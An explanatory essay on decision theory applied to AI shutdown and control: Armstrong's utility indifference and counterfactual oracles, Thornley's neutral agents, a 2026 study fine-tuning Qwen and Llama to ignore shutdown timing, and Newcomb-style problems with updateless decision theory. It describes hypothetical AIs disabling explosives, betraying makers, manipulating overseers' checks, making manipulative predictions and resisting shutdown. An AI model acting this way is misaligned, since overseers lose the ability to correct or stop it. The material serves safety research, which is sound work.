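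Suppose result 1 has a probability of 0.99 and always sets off the explosives, while result 0 never does. The AI expects a utility of 80 without an explosion and 5 with one, so its expected utility is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.75. If it could disable the explosives by giving up 1 unit of utility, it would have 79 whatever the result, so an ordinary maximiser would disable them. Armstrong's correction adds 75 to the utility of every world with an explosion. Leaving the explosives alone then gives an expected utility of 80 and disabling them gives 79, so the AI leaves them alone. It may still betray its makers, but it will probably do so without disarming the explosives first, because skipping that step makes the plan simpler.

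Because each branch is worth U₀, the AI plans before the measurement as if the result will be 0. Utility indifference is therefore another way to make an agent act as if something won't happen. Unlike the AI in the wire example, this AI still prefers some result-1 worlds to others, because all result-1 worlds with the same history get the same correction.

Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, so that the probability of each result stays fixed. If the AI worked out in advance that result 0 was impossible, calculating U₀ would mean dividing zero by zero. An AI that can redesign itself is also dangerous, because it might raise the utility of betrayal in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

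### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the general result behind the wire example in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). An agent has effective disbelief in an event Z (in the wire example, the absence of a miracle) if it acts as if Z could never happen. Rewards here are numbers attached to complete histories of observations and actions, and a policy is a rule for what to do after each partial history.

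Their Theorem 13 states that the following two agents behave in the same way if no policy can change the probability of Z. The first maximises a reward R and treats Z as impossible. The second has accurate probabilities, and its reward is a constant c if Z happens and R if it doesn't.

To prove it, let q be the probability that Z will not happen, given the history so far.

1. For any policy π, take all the histories in which Z does not happen, multiply the probability of each by its reward R, and add the products. Call the sum S(π).
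2. The disbelieving agent discards the histories in which Z happens, and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. It therefore values the policy at D(π) = S(π)/q.
3. The accurate agent values the policy at A(π) = (1 − q)c + S(π), which equals (1 − q)c + qD(π).
4. Since q is the same for every policy, A(π) is D(π) multiplied by one positive constant with another constant added. The two agents rank all policies in the same order, so the same policies are best for both.

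Someone certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows that the coin is fair will do the same if their reward on heads is fixed whatever they bet.

Step 4 needs q to be the same for every policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If the agent can influence Z, then q varies with the policy, and the accurate agent's value becomes

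A(π) = c + q(π) × (D(π) − c).

The agent now has a reason to prevent Z if it can get more than c when Z fails to happen, and a reason to bring Z about if it would get less. The constant made no difference before, but now it determines which of these the agent tries to do. If the AI in the wire example could get 10 units in a miracle, it would try to stir up the gas with c at 0 and to shield the wire with c at 20.

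### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a robot at a concert venue where only adults may drink. Each person who arrives is equally likely to be an adult or a minor, and two times out of three they look like what they are. The robot can give them a wristband, refuse them one, or ask for ID and lose 1 unit. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the person afterwards, correct any mistake and penalise the robot 1 unit for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 unit for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

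If only the first job counted, the robot would go by people's looks. It would be wrong a third of the time, so its expected loss would be 1/300 of a unit per person. When both jobs count, going by looks is worth 149/300, or about 0.5 units, because half the people get a wristband and then a drink. Giving everyone a wristband is worth 0.99 units, so the robot does that. Its reward at the bar depends on who has a wristband, which is largely the robot's own decision.

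The robot can't influence whether a human checks someone's ID, and Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the chance of a check as 1%. Their solution is to count both rewards only if a human checks, and to give the robot zero otherwise. The robot then acts as if a human will check everybody. Giving a minor a wristband would now bring a fine and no sale, since the human would take the wristband away. Asking for ID has an expected cost of 1/100 and going by looks only 1/300, so the robot goes by looks.

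If someone who looked like an adult comes to the bar still wearing a wristband, either nobody checked them or a human did and found that they were an adult. The probability of a check is only 2/299, but the robot's choice affects its reward only if there was one. So it serves the drink as if a human had confirmed the person's age, much as the AI in the wire example treats the arriving code as the work of a miracle. The new reward removes the robot's motive for giving everyone a wristband but doesn't make it better at judging ages, so it still serves the third of minors who look like adults.

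The solution fails if the robot can influence the checks. If there is a check, it can expect 1/2 a unit from sales minus 1/3 in fines, or 1/6 of a unit. With a 1% chance of a check, its expected reward is 1/600 of a unit per person. If the robot found that behaving erratically made the staff check everybody, its expected reward would be a hundred times higher. And if the designers had set the reward without a check at 1 instead of 0, the robot would try to keep the staff away.

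Another solution is to replace a riggable event with a related one that the robot can't affect. The reward for serving a drink could depend on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for ID. That depends only on the person's age, so the robot again gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults. But this solution doesn't suit cases where humans want the actual event, such as a button press, to control what the agent does.

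### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong applied the same idea to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to make predictions that come true because people read them. If it forecasts that a company's shares will become worthless, investors may lose confidence and the company may go bankrupt.

A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when its operators erase its answer before anyone reads it. They do this on randomly chosen occasions, and an automatic system later compares the erased answer with what happened. When people read the answer, the reward is zero. Erasure is X here, and the oracle can't affect it because a random draw decides it. The oracle therefore gives whatever answer would be most accurate if nobody read it, even if people read 99 answers in 100.

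Suppose a company's shares will be worth 50 if nobody reads a forecast. A published forecast of 50 would raise them to 55, and a published forecast of 0 would ruin the company and make them worthless. An ordinary oracle does best to forecast 0, because publishing that forecast makes it exactly right. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 50, because a forecast of 0 would be wrong by 50 if nobody read it. If people read the forecast of 50, it is wrong by 5. So a counterfactual oracle's forecasts are most useful when readers don't react to them much. Comparing them with an ordinary oracle's forecasts shows how far a forecast could influence events.

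The idea also works without rewards. A program that predicts the next observation in a sequence can receive a special message after each erasure. If it always predicts what would follow that message, it too forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

If erasures are rare, such an oracle learns slowly in training, and it may learn the wrong lessons from the zero rewards it gets when its answers aren't erased. The operators can avoid the second problem by training it only on the erased answers. A new oracle may also try out answers roughly at random, and people will read most of them. One of these could be dangerously persuasive, but the design gives the oracle no reason to look for such an answer, and random text is very unlikely to persuade anyone.

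The oracle must also care only about the question it is answering. If it cared about later rewards, it would also care how people reacted to today's answer.

### Objections to the construction

In the wire example, people will almost certainly be living in a branch the AI doesn't care about, and it would accept any loss there for the slightest gain in the branch where the miracle happens. Suppose it can take electricity that the second AI would need. It plans for the branch where the second AI has erased itself, so taking the electricity does no harm there. But the code will almost certainly arrive, and the second AI will then be short of electricity.

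An AI that cares only about the miracle branch, where X happens, disregards only the harm that depends on X not happening. Most actions have similar effects whether or not X happens. If u counts a burnt-down laboratory as a loss, the AI won't burn one down, because the laboratory would burn in the miracle branch too. This is a better defence of the design than saying that it is only a way of finding out what an AI would do if it believed in X. An AI that really believed in X would do the same, but an AI acting on a false belief can be dangerous too, so that defence helps only if the test keeps the AI from affecting anything important.

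Counterfactual oracles face another problem when several groups use them to predict the same thing, such as the stock market. Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't stop people from reading the others. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that the others' forecasts have influenced, and together they could come to make manipulative predictions even though none can influence its own score. The groups could prevent this by using the same random draw to decide whether to erase all their answers to a question, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate.

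The designers must also define X exactly. For the wire, they have to specify what counts as a miracle at a particular place and time, and make sure that the AI can't cause one. Armstrong regards this as a practical problem, not a flaw in the theory. Critics reply that the approach relies on outwitting a system that may be much more intelligent than its designers, and that a single overlooked case could defeat it. One could say the same of most work on AI safety. The oracle design at least addresses a cause of manipulation, by removing the reward for influencing readers. But it also needs an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with, and building one may be just as hard.

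Thornley raises two further problems for agents that act as if nobody will ever shut them down, as the AI in *Utility indifference* does. Such agents have no reason to keep their shutdown mechanism in working order. They will also make long-term investments even when humans are almost certain to shut them down before the investments pay off.

### Thornley's neutral agents

Thornley proposes training agents to ignore the probabilities of a whole set of branches. A trajectory is a possible course of events up to the point when humans shut the agent down, and its length is the time that takes. An ordinary maximiser weights each length by its probability, so it has a reason to resist shutdown if it could do more by running for longer.

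Thornley would train the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, which for Thornley means that it chooses between them at random. With some further assumptions, it has preferences between uncertain options only when they give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley argues that any two options open to a competent agent in the real world will meet this condition, because such an agent never gives a length a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence could change.

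The next condition is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. Thornley's example is an ice-cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour each customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavours would waste a dollar by bribing the server to bias the wheel.

Together these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Suppose two options have the same possible lengths, and one is at least as good as the other given every length and better given at least one. The agent then chooses the better one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips may be able to resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

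| Option | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because it then makes one more paperclip whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time. Thornley thinks that resisting will nearly always leave an agent with less of what it wants, since it uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. There are exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient place, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down.

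Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which each option is better at a different length. Suppose the agent can take $1 now, or invest it and receive $3 later if it is still running. Taking the money is better if shutdown is early, and investing is better if shutdown is late. To cover such cases, Thornley adds four conditions:

- Among options that all have the same certain length, the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. This gives each length its own utility function.
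- The agent's preferences fix a common unit for these functions. For example, it may be indifferent between an even chance of "$1 and early shutdown" or "nothing and late shutdown", and an even chance of "nothing and early shutdown" or "$1 and late shutdown". A dollar then counts equally at both lengths.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If two options give the lengths the same probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent after mixing each, in the same proportion, with any third option.

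Thornley proves that such an agent satisfies Neutrality+. If two options have the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses the one whose conditional utilities have the larger sum. Taking the dollar has conditional utilities of 1 for early shutdown and 1 for late shutdown, for a total of 2. Investing has 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

The proof links investing to taking the dollar through intermediate options. The first has conditional utilities of 0 at early shutdown and 2.5 at late shutdown, with an even chance of each. Investing is at least as good at both lengths and better at one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing to this option. Moving 1.25 units from late shutdown to early shutdown gives a second option, with 1.25 at each length. The agent is indifferent between the first and second options because of the common unit. The second option is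 better than taking the dollar at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to taking the dollar. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar. With more than two lengths, the mixing condition allows the same transfers between any pair.

Such an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the probabilities of the different lengths, though its actual beliefs about them can be accurate. The probabilities it acts on need not be equal, because its trainers can make a dollar at one length count for half as much as a dollar at another. Armstrong's AI in the wire example gives all the weight to one branch, whereas Thornley's agent gives some weight to every length and keeps those weights fixed whatever it does.

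### What neutral agents get wrong

A neutral agent, which ignores its effect on when it will be shut down, can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so working is worth $100 in expectation and stealing $3. But stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing.

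A neutral agent also has a reason to change which outcomes fall within each branch. In another example, a coin toss will show whether the agent can earn an extra $3. If it can, humans are likely to shut it down early, before it can collect the money. If it can't, they will shut it down late. The agent could build a robot beforehand that would resist early shutdown only if the extra $3 were available. This would raise the agent's average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, and leave its earnings given early shutdown at $2. The agent would therefore build the robot if it were free.

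If the robot cost $1, the two figures would sum to about 3.33 with the robot and 4.5 without it, so the agent wouldn't build it. Thornley expects such schemes to be costly in practice. A neutral agent would also choose the cheapest version of a scheme, which would probably be easy for humans to notice.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested whether training can produce this behaviour. They trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward for choosing a particular trajectory length fell each time the agent chose that length again, which encouraged varied choices. After training, both language models chose short and long trajectories almost equally often, and nearly always picked the best trajectory of the length they chose.

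A harder test used 500 prompts unlike those in training. In each, the model could make late shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score given each length, so a neutral agent would never do it. Before training, Qwen did it with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23, a large reduction that still left both well above zero.

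Llama also developed a tendency to avoid influencing shutdown when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it at every length. Some of its improvement may therefore reflect a general tendency not to interfere with shutdown. Qwen's choices matched the theory better, as it was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown left its score unchanged.

Neutrality doesn't guarantee that the agents a neutral agent builds will allow shutdown. The project's reply is that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to build other kinds in secret.

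*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates this objection, using a similar case from Joyce. The reasoning is a mistake for the tax dodger because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a short trajectory and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

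But Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents perform worse. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would collect 201 on average and the ordinary agent 400.

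Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do at the length it chose. The agent chooses at random here only because it can pick a length for certain, which Thornley thinks won't happen in the real world. But the agent can't be certain of the length when it chooses between working and stealing, and there the neutral agent expects $3 instead of $100.

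Whether these losses are worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters. Thorstad argues that the existing evidence doesn't show that they would resist a clear request to shut down to prevent a catastrophe. Thornley argues for accepting the losses because people can correct an agent's other faults as long as it lets them shut it down.

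## Whether acts and observations change a branch's weight

Studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass, so the probabilities she gives to the branches where she passes and fails should depend on whether she studies. If she treats these probabilities as fixed, she may reason that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, and wrongly conclude that she shouldn't study.

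*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* corrects the calculation by letting the weights differ between options. Suppose a student's probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

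Decision theorists agree about the student, but they disagree about what "the probability of passing if she studies" means. Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey's theory exemplifies, uses the probability of the branch given the act,

P(B given a) = P(a and B) ÷ P(a).

Evidential decision theory weights a branch B by its probability conditional on an act a, which is how confident the agent would be of B on learning that it will do a. Causal decision theory uses the probability that B would be actual if the agent did a, and an act can change that probability only through what it causes.

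The textbook illustrates the difference by supposing that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If Germany had had them, Hitler would probably have used them. If we instead suppose that Germany really did have them, we infer that something such as sabotage prevented their use, because we know that nobody used them. Causal weights come from the first kind of supposition and evidential weights from the second.

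The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several ways to define the causal weight. Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if I did a, B would be the case". David Lewis instead divided up the possibilities so that each branch specifies how everything the agent cares about depends causally on its acts. The agent can't influence which of these branches is actual, so each has a single probability, whichever act the agent chooses, and the formula for expected utility needs no change. Evidential and causal theories differ only if an act is evidence about something it doesn't influence. The two theories agree about the events that Armstrong and O'Rourke call unriggable.

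### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of disagreement in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money.

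| Theory | Option | Weight of "full" | Payoff if full | Weight of "empty" | Payoff if empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | 0.01 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Evidential | Two boxes | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | 0.99 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | One box | x | $1,000,000 | 1 − x | $0 | $1,000,000x |
| Causal | Two boxes | x | $1,001,000 | 1 − x | $1,000 | $1,000,000x + $1,000 |

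On the causal calculation, x is the agent's credence that the closed box is full. The choice comes too late to affect the contents, so x is the same in both rows. The stake in each branch is $1,000 in favour of two boxes, so two boxes are better by $1,000 whatever x is, and Savage's businessman would take both. An evidential agent can't add up weighted stakes this way, because the weight of each branch depends on the option. It takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

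Nozick found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only one.

### Good news and good results

People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Someone who wants money would therefore seem to have every reason to take one box. Causal decision theorists answer that one-boxers were lucky to be offered better options. They chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000. Taking one box didn't give them those better options, just as flying business class isn't what makes its passengers richer than those in economy.

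Which group did better depends on what we hold fixed when we compare them. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers on both sides claim their theory performs better without defining what that means. He measures a theory's performance by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a third one, in which each agent maximises its own estimate of what its utility would be.

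Causal decision theorists also appeal to better-informed advice. A friend who can see into the closed box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible would recommend taking both boxes, whether the closed box is full or empty. The agent knows this, so it doesn't need her to tell it. An evidentialist can point out that people who follow this advice usually leave with only $1,000, but would have to admit that taking one box is the worse choice given all the facts.

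An evidential agent would even pay not to learn what is in the closed box. If the predictor threatened to reveal the contents, the agent would know that it would take both boxes after seeing them, which is strong evidence that the closed box is empty. It therefore expects about $11,000 if it looks, but $890,000 if it pays $100,000 to keep the box closed and then takes only that box. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a proof by Nielsen (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information, and one by Bacon (2022) that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of actual value.

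Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* presents a version of Newcomb's problem without the open box and the extra thousand. Two boxes hold $100 each if a perfectly reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left one, and $10 each if it foresaw the right one. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste of money, whatever the boxes held, because their contents are identical. Gallow argues that the agent controls its confidence that the boxes hold $100 each, and mistakes this for control over the money.

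The same reasoning seems to lead to bad decisions about health. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, as tobacco companies once suggested, and smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook's example, smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking, so smoking has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining has one of −2. An agent who therefore abstains gives up a pleasure without making cancer any less likely.

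Evidentialists reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by causing a desire, an agent that notices the desire already has the evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Cancer is then equally probable whether or not the agent smokes, so it smokes. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended this reply to Newcomb's problem. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires may learn nothing more about the prediction from its choice, and evidential decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes. But some agents don't know themselves so well, and Huttegger (2023) notes that evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent makes decisions.

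Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that the tickle defence doesn't cover and in which an evidential agent gives far too much weight to an unlikely branch. An artificial agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the message.

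Given the message, the scandal has a weight of 1 if the agent refuses and 0 if it pays, so the agent pays. But the researcher can foresee this and will ask for the money whenever there is no scandal. The agent's expected loss is therefore 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of $0.6 million, all from the scandal.

Evidential weights are more attractive for voting. The textbook describes a supporter who values victory at 100 units and defeat at −100, and who loses 1 unit by voting. The chance of casting the decisive vote is about 1 in 10,000, so the causal gain is only 0.02 units. But the supporter also thinks that 1–2% of the candidate's other supporters will reach the same decision for the same reasons. Voting is evidence that they will vote too, and if this raises the probability of victory by more than half a percentage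 point, an evidential agent votes. A causal agent objects that those people will do the same whether or not this supporter votes.

Causal decision theory also has a problem when choosing an option is evidence that the alternative would be better. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted where he will be. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more confident he should be that Death will be there, and the better Damascus looks. If he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. His credence about where Death will be changes as he deliberates, although his choice doesn't influence where Death will be. These changes leave him with no stable choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem they don't affect the decision, because taking two boxes is better at every value of x.

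A causal agent might also take one box if it suspects that it is a simulation. The predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, in which case the simulated agent's choice determines whether the box is full. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the agent has a credence of one half in being the simulation, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation. By the threshold rule, any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough to favour taking one box.

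Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind make causal decision theory compatible with the policy that would have been best in advance, if predictions vary smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. If predictions change abruptly, no reasonable beliefs make the two compatible in some cases. Their suggestion that the agent might also identify with a prediction that involves no simulation is harder to accept.

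### Probabilities for one's own acts

Evidential weights have the probability of the act, P(a), in the denominator. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own options while deciding between them. If they are right, evidential weights are undefined.

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) summarises an argument that links probabilities to bets. Normally, the odds at which someone will bet on an event show how probable they think it is. But if someone offers you a bet that you will drink red wine tonight, you can make sure of winning. Whether you accept depends on the prize and on how much you would mind drinking red, so your willingness to bet doesn't show how probable you think it is that you will drink it. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, puts more emphasis on the claim that probabilities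 for one's own acts play no useful role in deliberation.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek points out that you may well have a probability for drinking red wine before you start to deliberate, and denies that you must lose it when you do. Joyce, replying to Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), argues that the problem lies in using bets to measure such probabilities. Offering a bet on an act can change how likely the act is, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. This makes the probability hard to measure, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

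Joyce adds that causal decision theory permits probabilities for acts but doesn't need them, so the objection is more serious for evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists who accept the objection would even avoid the problem in Damascus, which arises only because the man treats his own leanings as evidence of what he will do.

An agent that assigns probabilities to its own acts still has to divide by zero when it conditions on an act a that it is certain it won't do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. If it supposes that it takes that action, it infers that it is damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action may look worse than the alternative. Evidential weights can favour stranger branches when the act is less probable.

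### The counterfactual mugging

Evidential and causal agents both update on what they observe, so they give zero weight to any branch that an observation rules out. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where this seems to cost them money.

Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about this after the coin has landed tails.

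| Branch | Weight before the toss | Weight after seeing tails | Agent that pays on tails | Agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 1 | −$100 | $0 |

With the weights from before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the agent updates, paying is worth −$100, so evidential and causal agents both refuse, although either would have agreed to the deal in advance.

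Wei Dai set out what came to be called updateless decision theory in another LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent keeps the probabilities it had before any observation. Dai's first version evaluated one response at a time, but in the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalises, the agent chooses a whole policy, f, which assigns a response to every possible observation. The policy's expected utility is

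EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E ranges over the possible courses of events, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy without looking at its observations, and uses them only to look up the response that the policy prescribes. In the mugging, it sees tails and pays.

Such an agent behaves normally most of the time because what it does now usually makes no difference in the branches that its observations rule out, even though those branches keep their weight. In one of Dai's examples, an agent has to give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. If the first ball is red, the best policy is to say 4/9 for the next one, just as an agent that updates would. The mugging is different because Omega's prediction links the two branches, so paying on tails makes a difference of $10,000 on heads.

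The agent pays for the sake of a branch that it knows isn't actual, and it may do so even if that branch was unlikely from the start. If the coin had only a 1% chance of landing heads, the policy of paying would be worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1, so an updateless agent would still hand over the $100. Since the agent now knows the coin landed tails, the weight it gives to heads can't be its degree of belief in heads, but might instead express how much it cares about what happens in that branch.

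An agent that chose the best policy using the weights from after the toss would still refuse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on its observations if it is to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act.

Dai's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it treats its choice as the output of a computation that the predictor has also carried out. Changing the output therefore changes the prediction, although the choice causes nothing in the past. Ignoring observations doesn't settle this case, because the agent observes nothing that it could ignore. Soares and Fallenstein favour treating a choice as the output of a computation, but acknowledged in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalise this.

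### Paying for a branch that is not actual

An agent that updates may give up money to stop itself from updating. If it knew of Omega's game in advance, it could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that choosing policies can't do worse than updating, judged by the agent's prior probabilities, because the available policies include responding to each observation as an updating agent would.

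*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game to show that this kind of reasoning doesn't require imaginary beings. Alice receives a high or a low card, with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. She loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is high. If she never shows her card, p is 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Showing a low card would reduce that loss to nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. So when Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to reduce her loss in the branch where her card is high, even though she knows she isn't in that branch.

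In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. The updateless policy of paying gains $9,900 in both branches, while refusing gains nothing. An agent that updates still refuses, because its $10,000 depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

Another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, about blackmail, shows how such a policy can lose money. A researcher can release a virus that will cost an artificial agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. The researcher therefore releases the virus against an updating agent, which would pay once the virus was out, but not against an updateless agent, which would refuse. If the researcher misjudged the updateless agent and released the virus anyway,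 the agent would still refuse, and would lose $50 million more than if it had paid. The updateless policy still has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of such a mistake is below two thirds.

Critics say that an updateless agent gets nothing for its $100. Nesov's own description makes this hard to deny, since the agent will never meet Omega again and paying improves neither its reputation nor its chances in some future game. One defender replied in the comments that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays should pay when the time comes. But it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. Many causal decision theorists say the same about taking one box.

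*On Functional Decision Theory* presses this point against functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents that would leave the $1,000 behind usually see a million dollars in the other box, while agents that would take both usually see that it is empty. The first group does better, but someone who sees both the million and the thousand still gets $1,000 more by taking both. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the updateless recommendations but treats them as cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. This explains why someone might pay, without claiming that paying gets them anything.

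The verdict also depends on which earlier probabilities the agent uses. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent knows it will meet one of the two but not which. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 if the agent meets Omega, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 if it meets No-mega. Refusing is therefore better if the prior probability of No-mega is above about 33%. An updateless agent with that prior would still refuse after meeting Omega, even though it would then know that No-mega wasn't there.

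Defenders can say that No-mega deserves far less prior weight than this, but the agent then needs a sensible prior for beings it has never had reason to think about. *Embedded Agency* calls updateless decision theory an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but says the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation.

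## The view that choices fix only the product of probability and utility

An updateless agent's weights aren't always its degrees of belief. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser's choices don't show that its weights are degrees of belief, though it is natural to assume they are. Its choices depend only on the products of probabilities and stakes, so an agent that thinks a branch unlikely but cares greatly about what happens there can choose exactly like one that thinks the branch likely and cares less.

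The homeowner described earlier puts the probability of a flood at 1/1,000. Her seal leaves her 3,000 units better off in a flood and 2 units worse off otherwise. Suppose her neighbour thinks a flood is a hundred times as likely, but keeps only old furniture on the ground floor.

| | Probability of a flood | Stake in a flood | Stake × probability | Stake without a flood | Stake × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
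| Homeowner | 0.001 | 3,000 | 3 | −2 | −1.998 |
| Neighbour | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | −2.22 | −1.998 |

Both seal their doors, and each gains an expected 1.002 units by doing so. They will also agree about every other choice, as long as the neighbour's utilities are always a hundredth of the homeowner's in a flood and 1.11 times hers without one.

The recipe works for any number of branches. Replace each probability p(B) by another, q(B), and multiply the utility of everything in that branch by p(B)/q(B). Then

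Σ q(B) × [p(B)/q(B)] × U(a given B) = Σ p(B) × U(a given B).

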